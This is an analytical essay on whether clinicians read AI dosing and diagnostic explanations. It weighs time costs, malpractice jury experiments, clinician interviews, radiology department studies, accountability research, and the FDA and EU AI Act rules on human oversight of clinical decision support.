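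Another option is to show the explanation only when the doctor and the AI disagree, which is when people seem to read more closely. Suppose the AI is wrong for 10 of 100 patients, and the doctor disagrees with it on 25, including 7 of the 10 errors. The other numbers are the same as in the first example. The table gives the net gain in minutes compared with accepting every dose without reading the explanation. The tired doctor catches 40 percent of errors, and each minute of effort counts 1.5 times as much as it does for a rested doctor.

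| Explanations shown | Rested doctor | Tired doctor | Rested doctor, each mistake costing ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all 100 patients | 26 | −84 | 2,420 |
| Only for the 25 disagreements | 90 | 36 | 2,279 |

Showing fewer explanations is better for both doctors when mistakes do little harm. For the tired doctor, reading all 100 explanations is worse than reading none. When mistakes are very harmful, the rested doctor does slightly better by reading them all, because she might catch some of the three errors that she and the AI share.

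The system also needs the dose the doctor would have chosen, so she must enter it first, which takes up most of the time she would have saved by accepting the suggestion. A hospital could ask for her dose only for the drugs where a wrong dose does the most harm.

Shortening explanations may save more time than hiding them. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of an AI's recommendations on very small screens. When explanations were always displayed, structured ones added about 60 percent less time than unstructured ones. Showing the structured explanations adaptively saved no more time than always displaying them.

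Ancker and colleagues advise cutting repeated alerts for the same patient, which would also work for explanations. If a system updates a sepsis dose every hour and gives the same five reasons each time, the doctor will soon stop reading them. It could show the full list once and then only what has changed, so that any new reason is the only thing to read.

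## What clinicians fear from liability and how jurors judge them

If a wrong dose harms the patient on the morning round, he may sue the doctor who prescribed it. His lawyers could accuse her of accepting the AI's suggestion without reading the explanation, or of overriding a correct suggestion. Fear of either accusation may change what she does at the bedside.

### Negligence and AI advice

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. A bad outcome alone isn't enough, because the doctor breaches her duty only if she falls below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same circumstances.

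Countries differ in who judges clinicians. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compares the United States and Germany. American lay juries usually hear from medical experts hired by each side and decide which to believe. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter.

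English courts start from a 1957 case, Bolam, in which a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because nobody had given him a relaxant drug or held him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether either was necessary. The court found no negligence, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted giving the treatment without them. A 1997 case, Bolitho, made clear that this opinion must also have a logical basis, as Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*.

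Courts consider how likely and how serious the harm was, how hard it would have been to prevent, and how useful the conduct was to society. This resembles the cost-benefit view, but a court counts the harm to the patient in full, whereas a hurried doctor may discount it. A judge will see a minute's reading as very little trouble if the explanation would have revealed a dangerous dose.

AI advice complicates liability because doctors have had little time to settle on a normal way of using it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports that legal scholars had warned that the law favours standard care, so a doctor who follows an AI's unusual advice takes on more legal risk. Berz, however, cites a 2019 argument that once machines are demonstrably better than doctors at some kinds of diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors to use them.

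### Legal risk and the reading threshold

In the first example of the formula, the doctor loses 30 minutes of effort by either accepting a wrong dose or rejecting a right one. Fear of a lawsuit could increase either loss.

| Change to the example | Reading threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 76 seconds |
| Rejecting right advice costs three times as much | 11 seconds |
| Accepting wrong advice costs three times as much | 292 seconds |
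| Both cost three times as much | 227 seconds |

A doctor who mainly fears being sued for overriding good advice does better to accept the AI's dose without reading the explanation, because reading it might lead her to reject a correct dose. A doctor who mainly fears being sued for following bad advice should be willing to read for nearly five minutes, or to work out the dose herself. Whether reading is worthwhile therefore depends more on which mistake she fears being sued for than on the size of the legal risk.

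The formula uses losses as the doctor perceives them, so her beliefs about the law affect her behaviour even when they are wrong.

### What clinicians say they fear

Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians, from second-year residents to experienced clinicians. They showed each one a mock-up of a patient record with an AI recommendation and an explanation, and asked how they would use it to choose a drug dose. The researchers deliberately didn't mention the law in their questions.

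All ten physicians worried that doctors would rely on the AI without thinking critically. One imagined a computer diagnosing a patient's chest pain as acid reflux, and the doctor treating the reflux and missing a heart attack. Another said that not having to think is tempting when work gets busy. Mansi and Riedl point out that such a lapse could count as negligence, though the physicians worried about patients as well as lawsuits.

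Most of the physicians said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them. Mansi and Riedl attribute this to fear of extra liability, but one physician said her reason was that she would defer to sources that had been reliable in the past, which is more about trust than law. Another thought disregarding the AI carried little risk, saying that if it offered three horrible options, you would do your own thing and "there's no harm no foul".

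Three of the ten weren't sure how an AI would affect the ways they protect themselves legally. One worried about having to record why she had rejected a recommendation. If she wrote that it didn't match the guidelines, a lawyer could ask which guidelines she meant and how well she knew them.

Larger surveys suggest that fear of lawsuits is common, at least among radiologists. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which more than 52 percent named this fear as a source of stress. The paper also cites a European survey in which 41 percent of radiologists expected to be legally responsible for harm involving an AI, and another 41 percent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

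Radiologists also trust an AI far less when it contradicts them. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), 33 of 65 radiologists said they trusted a tool for finding brain bleeds when it agreed with them, and two said they did when it disagreed. But only 12 thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, so they may have been judging the tool on its record rather than thinking about lawsuits.

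Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 staff at an American HIV clinic, four of them physicians, a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of treatment failure. Prescribers raised liability and decision-making authority more often than other staff, but the researchers don't report how often. One participant would open the explanation only if the AI's risk level differed from their own impression, which is not the same as disregarding the AI. This fits the earlier evidence that people read more when an AI disagrees with them.

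These small studies of prototypes record what clinicians expect to do. They suggest that clinicians associate legal risk with following an AI's advice too readily.

### How jurors and medical experts judge a dose

Tobia and colleagues tested how potential jurors judge doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice. In March 2020, they gave each of about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, and participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

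Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with American and German adults, and in 2023 and 2024 with physicians from four German university hospitals. The physicians stood in for the experts whom German courts appoint. The table shows average ratings, where higher numbers mean more reasonable.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
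|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted a nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.06 |
| Rejected a nonstandard dose and gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected a standard dose and gave a nonstandard one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper gives one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, which is a misprint on a scale that ends at 7. Its other figures imply about 6.06.)

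In all four groups, the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give a standard dose got the lowest rating. She had also gone against ordinary practice, so her rating alone doesn't show how much people minded her rejecting the AI. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, Americans rated a dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it than if the AI had recommended the other one. They rated the standard dose 0.68 points higher than the nonstandard one. The AI's recommendation therefore affected ratings nearly twice as much as standard practice did, contrary to what the legal scholars had predicted.

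Tacconelli and colleagues say their American results replicate the earlier ones. The order of the four ratings is the same, but the AI's support raised ratings by only 0.42 points in 2023, about a third as much as before. Tobia and colleagues had expected the legal incentive to accept AI advice to grow as AI became more common. If anything, the newer figures suggest that it shrank, though the two studies recruited participants differently and worded the question slightly differently.

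When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, none of the three newer groups rated accepting it significantly differently from rejecting it. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two decisions statistically equivalent, but their test rules out only differences larger than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points among Americans. The German physicians' result is compatible with a rating up to 0.67 points higher for accepting than for rejecting.

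The physicians were also more lenient, rating the doctor's decision 0.67 points higher on average than Americans did. They rated a doctor who accepted a nonstandard dose as highly as one who accepted a standard dose. They may have been more impressed by the AI than lay people were, or more willing to assume that another doctor had a good reason for an unusual dose.

Even the lowest average rating in the newer experiments, 4.73, is above the middle of the scale, so people leaned on average towards thinking that a careful doctor could have made any of these decisions. An average doesn't show how many people would have found the doctor liable, so the experiments are better evidence about which decisions look worse than about how often doctors would lose.

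### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which Brown psychologist Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked people for a verdict instead of a rating. More than 1,300 adults considered lawsuits against radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Some read that no AI was involved, some that an AI had also missed the problem, and some that the AI had found it.

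In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 percent of jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI. Half did so when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. The drop from 56 to 50 percent could be due to chance, so a radiologist can't count on an AI's agreement to protect her. The rise to nearly three-quarters is much less likely to be due to chance.

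A radiologist accepts wrong advice when she agrees with an AI that misses a bleed, and rejects right advice when she overrules an AI that finds one. If her losses were only this legal risk and grew with the share of jurors against her, the loss from rejecting right advice would be about one and a half times the loss from accepting wrong advice. The reading threshold in the first example would then fall from 76 to 59 seconds. That change favors reading less, but it is much smaller than the effect of tripling the loss.

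Some participants also learned the AI's error rates, including the false omission rate, which is the share of scans the AI marks as clear that contain an abnormality. When people knew this rate, the proportion who sided with the patient after both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed fell from half to one-third. Bernstein thinks people tend to imagine that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and that knowing about its errors also makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

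A hospital that knows its system's error rates therefore has a legal reason to make them available. The rates also help doctors decide when to check the system's output.

### Reading the scan twice

In 2026, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient with stroke symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

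Half of the participants read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the others read that she had interpreted it both before and after. In the single-reading group, 106 of 142 (75 percent) thought she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) in the two-reading group. The 22-point gap is unlikely to be chance, but its size is fairly uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 11 to 33 points. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after a single reading, though these figures work out to 41 percent.

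The 53 percent is close to the 56 percent who found against a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment. Reading the scan first seems to have removed most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI, although comparing two separate experiments is risky. A slight majority still found against the radiologist.

The experiment changed two things, because the radiologist who read twice also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. The second reading or the independent first one may have impressed jurors. A third version, in which she reads the scan twice but only after seeing the AI's result, could separate the two effects. AJMC (2026), which reported on the study, adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

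An independent first reading clearly appeals to hospitals. It is a form of cognitive forcing, but people tend to stick to their first answer. The radiologist in this story did, and the second reading didn't help the patient. Jurors still gave her credit for the procedure, so the legal protection doesn't depend on whether the procedure catches errors.

### Are clinicians afraid of the wrong mistake?

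The physicians in the interviews mostly worried about following an AI too readily, whereas the mock jurors were hardest on doctors who overrode good advice. The physician who saw "no harm" in ignoring bad options was probably right, but a doctor can mistake a good option for a bad one. In the brain-bleed case, most jurors blamed the radiologist who made that mistake.

The mismatch is smaller for drug doses. The physicians planned to disregard an AI that contradicted their own judgement, which would often mean choosing the standard dose over an unusual one. In 2023, Americans rated that decision only 0.13 points below accepting the unusual dose, which isn't a significant difference. A doctor who follows guidelines doesn't seem to take much extra legal risk, so the physician who told Mansi and Riedl that doing so "protects you from liability" had a reasonable point. The risk is clearer when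 a doctor departs from standard care against the AI's advice.

Clinicians may also be slow to learn this. Mansi and Riedl cite research showing that doctors misjudge their legal risk and that changes in the law barely affect how they perceive it. Most will never see a case like theirs reach a verdict. A doctor may worry about the wrong mistake for years, and her reading threshold will reflect that worry rather than how a jury would judge her.

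None of these experiments varied whether the doctor had read an explanation, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. The results suggest that reading one could either help or hurt the doctor's case. Jurors gave credit for an extra reading of the scan, so they might also give credit for studying the AI's reasons. But they blamed a radiologist more when she had a correct warning, so a doctor who read a good explanation and still overrode the AI could look worse than one who never opened it.

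Researchers could test this by adding a heat map to the brain-bleed story. In one version, the radiologist would never open it. In the others, she would open it and either write down why she disagreed with the AI or record nothing. If jurors were most lenient toward the radiologist who gave a reason, doctors would have a legal incentive to read explanations when they disagree with the AI, which is also when reading them is most likely to be useful.

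### More checking or more compliance?

Fear of liability could make doctors more careful, because a doctor who knows she will have to defend a dose has a reason to check it for mistakes. All but one of the physicians in Mansi and Riedl's interviews planned to start with the patient's details, check their thinking against a medical algorithm, and look at the AI's recommendation last. It would be hard to accuse a doctor who did this of relying blindly on the AI.

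Fear of lawsuits could also lead doctors to practice defensive medicine, which means protecting themselves by, for example, ordering extra tests or referring difficult patients to someone else. Mansi and Riedl cite a 2010 survey in which 78 percent of American physicians strongly agreed that it was becoming riskier to rely on clinical judgement instead of tests. They also report that defensive medicine raises costs without clearly improving care.

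Clinicians who fear liability may protect themselves by agreeing with AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain-bleed experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with it: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects this to lead to unnecessary scans and anxiety for patients. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, similarly expect physicians to rely on AI more if using it shields them from liability, even when its recommendation is counterintuitive.

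Complying with the AI can harm the patient. If the AI wrongly reported a bleed in someone whose stroke came from a clot, a radiologist who agreed might deprive him of the drug he needed. Both lawsuits in the 2025 experiment and the one in 2026 were about missed abnormalities, so they don't show how jurors would judge a doctor who followed a false alarm. If jurors blamed that doctor just as much, doctors would have less incentive to comply than Baird suggests.

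A third possibility is that doctors document more without checking more. One of Mansi and Riedl's physicians said she was much more comfortable prescribing a drug if she could document that she had reviewed a specialist's notes. Doctors could come to open AI explanations for the same reason. The hospital's computer would record that a doctor had opened an explanation even if she closed it after two seconds, so click records would show more engagement when nobody was reading more. Bernstein and his co-author Brian Sheppard, a law professor, stressed careful documentation in an interview with AJMC (2026), but a note written after a decision can't improve that decision.

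No study appears to have measured how fear of a lawsuit changes what clinicians do with an AI explanation. The nearest evidence is Johnson's experiment with the cartoon creatures, where higher stakes led people to accept more of the AI's wrong answers, but the stakes did not include being sued.

Researchers could tell these effects apart in a simulation with real doctors by warning half of them that a court might later see which explanations they had opened. If the warning led to more careful checking, the doctors would open more explanations, spend longer on them and catch more wrong doses. If it only led to paperwork, they would open more explanations without catching more wrong doses. If it made them compliant, they would accept more suggestions, both right and wrong.

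For now, the interviews suggest that American physicians would rather trust their own judgment than follow the AI. That may change if radiologists hear about colleagues who lost a lawsuit because an AI had found what they missed. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so a patient's lawyers could easily find any disagreement between the AI and the radiologist.

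### Does due diligence require an explanation?

Lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether a doctor can responsibly use an AI that doesn't explain itself. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus or trend over time.

Supporters of requiring AI explanations argue that a doctor who acts on a prediction without knowing the basis for it hasn't done her job properly. If the prediction conflicts with her diagnosis, they argue, she can't examine how the AI reached it and so has no rational way to settle the disagreement. If the patient then sues, she can't show that following the advice was reasonable, since she knows only what the machine recommended. Some supporters fear that doctors will follow the machine without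 question to avoid blame.

Opponents reply that doctors already use many things they can't explain. Blackman and Veerapen reject a popular comparison with MRI scanners because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics. They prefer a comparison with clinical guidelines, where about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors consider such a recommendation alongside everything else they know about the patient, and could do the same with an unexplained AI suggestion. On this view, a court should judge the whole decision, and evidence that the AI performs well can be a good reason for consulting it.

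The comparison with guidelines works better for general advice than for a dose calculated for one patient. A doctor can read a guideline and see that it doesn't cover pregnant women. She can't tell from a dose alone whether the AI system covers them, though she might if she knew which patients the developers trained it on. Blackman and Veerapen think that kind of information is enough, and that an explanation of each answer is helpful but not essential.

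Berz argues that English law should require doctors to use or rely on an AI only when their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge its advice in context. This means having information about the system before the hospital adopts it and some way to interpret each result afterwards. Good average performance isn't enough, because a system can outperform doctors overall and still be systematically wrong about a minority of patients.

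Berz's proposal would protect doctors who decline to follow an AI they can't interpret. She also thinks a court could draw conclusions against a hospital or developer that failed to keep or disclose information about how the system reached its answer. Otherwise, those who control an opaque system would benefit in court from its opacity.

One argument in Blackman and Veerapen's review compares two equally well-tested systems that make the same harmful mistake, only one of which is interpretable. If the doctor seems more to blame in one case, explanations affect accountability. They probably do, but not always in the doctor's favour. An explanation that would have exposed the mistake makes her failure to notice it look worse, so adding explanations to a system can increase the legal risk for doctors who don't read them.

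The patient would also have to prove that not reading the explanation caused his injury. If Fok and Weld are right that most explanations can't be used to check the answer, this will often be impossible, because the doctor would have accepted the same dose after reading it. English courts decide causation on the balance of probabilities, so the patient would need to show that reading would more likely than not have prevented the harm. In the first example, checking catches 60 percent of errors, which might be enough. If it caught 30 percent, he would probably lose on this point, however careless the doctor had been.

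A general duty to read every explanation would therefore be hard to justify. A duty limited to explanations that are quick to read and good at exposing dangerous mistakes makes more sense, and a court applying the usual test of risk against burden might well adopt it.

### Mock jurors and real cases

Tacconelli and colleagues say there aren't yet enough real negligence cases involving medical AI to study, so researchers rely on hypothetical ones. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and the rest can take years. Jury research still matters for settlements, because both sides bargain with a likely verdict in mind.

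The invented cases leave out much of a trial. Participants read a short account and answered alone, without hearing opposing experts or arguing with other jurors. In the dose experiments, the researchers told them that the treatment had caused the harm, which real defendants often dispute. In a real trial, a good expert witness could explain why the radiologist's reading was reasonable, or make the bleed look obvious by showing it to the jury on a large screen.

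Many participants also had trouble with the task. Of the 2,060 people who finished Tobia and colleagues' survey, 693 failed questions that tested whether they had understood the story. The main analysis excluded them, though the results held with them included. Tacconelli and colleagues' main results come from 1,202 of their 2,291 American participants.

All of these experiments also start after harm has occurred. A doctor deciding what to do has to consider how likely harm is, and the safest decision for the patient will usually be the safest legally too. Tobia and colleagues say that a doctor who is confident the AI is wrong should give the danger to the patient more weight than any legal advantage in following it.

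Some patients will soon find it easier to sue the manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient injured by a defective system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The patient still has to show that the system was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court can presume either one if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

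The directive doesn't change the rules for doctors. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to adapt fault-based claims to AI, but later withdrew it. Each country's negligence law therefore still determines whether a doctor was careless in following or rejecting an AI's advice.

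## What hospitals and regulators expect of the clinician

A court judges a doctor's decision only if something goes wrong, but her hospital influences every decision she makes. It decides how many patients she sees, what the screen shows first and what she has to write down, all of which affect how hard it is for her to check an AI suggestion.

Suppose the hospital wants a two-minute note whenever a doctor overrides the AI. In the first example of the formula, reading the explanation leads her to override the AI 7.8 percent of the time, made up of 6 percent where she catches an error and 1.8 percent where she rejects a correct dose. The note therefore adds an average of about nine seconds to the time each reading takes.

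| Decisions that need a two-minute note | Reading threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 76 seconds |
| Overrides only | 66 seconds |
| Acceptances only | 85 seconds |
| All | 76 seconds |

The clinician would still read a one-minute explanation under any of these policies. But if an override note feels like ten minutes' work, perhaps because a senior colleague will question her about it, she would read only explanations that take 29 seconds or less.

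Default settings work in a similar way. If the order form opens with the AI's dose already filled in, a doctor has to type only if she disagrees. Suppose typing takes her 30 seconds. On the cost-benefit view, filling in the dose lowers the threshold by only about two seconds, so it should hardly matter. On the habit view it could matter a lot, because a doctor acting out of habit signs whatever is in front of her. A hospital could test the two views by filling in the dose on some wards and leaving it blank on others.

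Targets for the number of patients seen make each minute more valuable, which lowers the threshold as other time pressures do. A department's norms are harder to express in a formula. If nobody on a ward opens the AI's explanations, a new doctor may never find out whether they are useful.

### Three departments in one hospital

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina watched 40 radiologists at an American teaching hospital for ten months from January 2019. They recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses in three departments that used AI. The tools gave no explanations, so the study shows when radiologists put effort into checking an AI's answer but not when they would read an explanation of it.

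In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion before considering the AI's, and the AI disagreed with them in most cases.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Heavy | Over 100 patients a day, under 3 minutes each | 7 or 8 a day, among 40 to 50 other cases |
| What the AI showed | Circles on the scan | Shapes on the mammogram | An age in years and months |
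| What radiologists could check it against | Hundreds of adjustable images, older scans | Mammograms, older images, patient records | One X-ray and a textbook |
| Usual response to disagreement | Investigated | Glanced and dismissed | Looked again and kept their own answer |

The lung radiologists took the AI seriously. When the AI marked three spots that one radiologist had passed over, he examined each and added two to his diagnosis. Another phoned a technician when the AI's results wouldn't load.

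After years of checking AI marks that turned out to be scars or harmless deposits, most of the breast radiologists had concluded that the AI didn't help. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. They seem to have weighed the effort early on and then acted from habit. They also couldn't act on some of the AI's results. One radiologist said that if a spot worried her but the AI classified it as normal, she couldn't use that as a reason to skip the biopsy, so checking why the AI hadn't marked it would have been pointless.

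The bone-age radiologists wanted to understand the AI but had no explanation of its answers. They estimate age in whole years, while the AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months". The developers' method could produce a map of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the answer, but the hospital hadn't installed that feature. Although the software entered the AI's answer in the report automatically, the radiologists rarely changed their minds. This is some evidence that defaults don't have a strong effect, at least on people who have already formed an opinion.

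Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that whether professionals investigate depends on whether the AI can reduce their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much other evidence they can examine. These factors correspond closely to the formula's terms for expected benefit, time required, and the chance of catching an error. The radiologists' attitudes to AI were similar across departments, so enthusiasm probably doesn't explain the difference.

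Still, three departments are a small sample, and they differed in the disease, the images, the tool and the workload all at once. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the lung radiologists' extra work improved their diagnoses, or whether the breast radiologists were sensible to dismiss what they saw as false alarms.

A manager would not have learned any of this from the computer records. Radiologists in all three departments routinely displayed the AI's results, so all three departments would have seemed to be using the AI.

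### Changing position from case to case

Clinicians may vary how they use AI. *Recalibrating AI in clinical decision-making* (2026) draws on 29 interviews with clinicians in various roles and identifies five orientations towards AI: withdrawn, concealed, selective, cautious and routine. The clinicians adjusted how much they used AI, how openly they used it and how much authority they gave it. They could move between orientations as the risk, their responsibility or the clinical situation changed.

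We would expect this shift under the cost-benefit view. It is hard to explain by a single fixed habit, but clinicians could also be following a few simple rules, such as being cautious with very sick patients. The evidence comes from interviews, in which clinicians may have described their decisions as more orderly than they were.

Concealed use is the most awkward of the five for a hospital. A rule about documenting AI advice won't affect a doctor who hides her use of AI, and a stricter rule might give her another reason to hide it.

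### Does accountability make people check?

A required note takes time, but it also means somebody may ask the doctor to defend her decision. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that requiring professionals to explain why they overrule an AI might motivate them to investigate its answers. Under the threshold calculation, the requirement would instead discourage investigation, since a doctor can avoid the note by agreeing with the AI.

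Wilkins, whose thesis reviews research on accountability in work with automation, found surprisingly little of it. One experiment Wilkins cites, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. People who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors with an automated aid. Accountability for something else, such as speed, didn't have the same benefit.

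Hospitals can measure a doctor's speed much more easily than her accuracy. A hospital knows how many patients she saw on Tuesday, but usually not how many of her sepsis doses were right. If it holds doctors accountable for what it can count, that may be the kind of accountability that doesn't help.

It may also be difficult to make professionals feel more accountable than they already do. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the benefit among people who perceived themselves as accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then tried to make professional pilots accountable in a flight simulator, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but the researchers looked for this pattern only afterwards. The feeling may not have caused the better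 performance, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Doctors resemble the pilots more than laboratory volunteers, so telling them that they are responsible for the dose may change very little.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used money to create pressure instead. They asked 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. They could earn 50 cents for a correct answer, and in one part of the experiment the workers also lost 80 cents for each wrong one.

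The threat of losing money made people spend 40 percent longer on their own first answer and 10 percent longer considering the AI's advice, but it didn't make them consistently better at telling good advice from bad. When a language model had written the explanation, they became slightly worse at both accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice. When the explanation was highlighted words, they became better at accepting right advice and no worse at resisting wrong advice.

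The reviews may have contained too little information for care to make a difference. People get only about 55 percent of them right unaided. The language model could also generate a justification for either answer to the same review, so, as Fok and Weld would expect, studying its text for longer was unlikely to help. The workers also lost only money and never had to explain themselves to anyone, so the experiment tests pressure more than accountability.

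A hospital could hold doctors accountable for accuracy without rewarding them for agreeing with the AI. It could ask for a note on one decision in 20, chosen at random, whether or not the doctor accepted the AI's dose. At two minutes a note, this would take an average of six seconds per decision. Doctors couldn't avoid the note by accepting the dose unread, and they would find it hard to write a good one about a dose they hadn't thought about.

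### Simulated psychologists

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) reports that an extra confirmation step raised acceptance of an AI's mental health assessments by 22.9 percentage points, which suggests that a small obstacle to overriding an AI has a large effect.

The researchers had a program make 480,000 simulated decisions about 276 recorded interviews, and no psychologists took part. For each decision, the program calculated a probability for each action, such as accepting the AI's rating or moving it up or down, and then picked an action at random using those probabilities. If it picked an override whose probability was below a set level, it changed the override to an acceptance. That level represented the obstacle to overriding, so more obstacles had to produce more acceptance because the programmers wrote that into the rules.

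The paper also reports that the extra step hardly slows decisions down, since 95 percent of them took less than about 139 milliseconds, which is too short for a person to read a sentence.

Cenacchi and colleagues say they designed the system to test software before live studies, and it may be useful for that. But they also suggest that the extra click could produce "a culture of calibrated acceptance" in a real clinic. The 22.9 points measure only how often simulated psychologists agreed with the AI, and more agreement is an improvement only if the additional suggestions they accept are right.

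Better evidence comes from real hospital systems, where making clinicians justify exceptions reduced inappropriate prescribing. Someone had already decided which of those prescriptions were inappropriate. No one has established in advance that an AI's dose is right for a particular patient, and a prompt that discourages overrides will discourage the good ones too.

### The FDA's test

American law assumes that some clinicians will check the software's reasons. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision support software from regulation as a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption. The software has to meet four criteria:

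1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device under FDA oversight. The criteria determine which products the agency regulates, but they don't prohibit unexplained AI or require doctors to read anything. Radiology tools fail the first criterion no matter how well their output is explained.

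FDA (2026) recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. The agency warns developers against overloading the clinician and suggests putting the most useful information first.

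The FDA says in the 29 January 2026 version of its guidance that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from ordinary records, but the rules would apply if the same program predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

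The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. The move makes sense, since the worry is whether anyone has time to check.

The FDA treats urgency as a feature of the decision, but it often comes from the clinician's workload. Choosing a long-term treatment for kidney failure isn't urgent, and the agency gives software that supports this choice as an example that can meet its criterion. In the example, the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind the recommendations. A doctor with 30 patients to see that afternoon may not have the time, but that doesn't change the software's status. The FDA says some developers may need to test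 whether their design works for users, but the criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a product can meet it even if no doctor ever reviews the basis for a recommendation.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on hospitals as well as developers. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Under the act, that person should also remain aware of automation bias.

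Hospitals that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lawyer could argue that "support" includes enough time to check the output, though this isn't written in the act.

These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the act, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Hospitals in the EU have almost two years to work out what overseeing AI in a medical device will involve on a normal shift.

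### Who provides the time?

A breast radiologist who spends three minutes on each of 100 patients reads for five hours a day. If reading an AI explanation added a minute per patient, she could see only 75 patients in that time. The FDA's guidance and the AI Act don't specify who should see the other 25.

Hospitals may instead press clinicians to work faster, since many buy AI to save time. Lebovitz and colleagues found that radiologists in all three departments they studied spent longer on cases with the AI, even simple ones. The researchers warn that managers who believe vendors' promises of efficiency may shorten the time allowed for each case, which would encourage clinicians to stop investigating the AI's answers.

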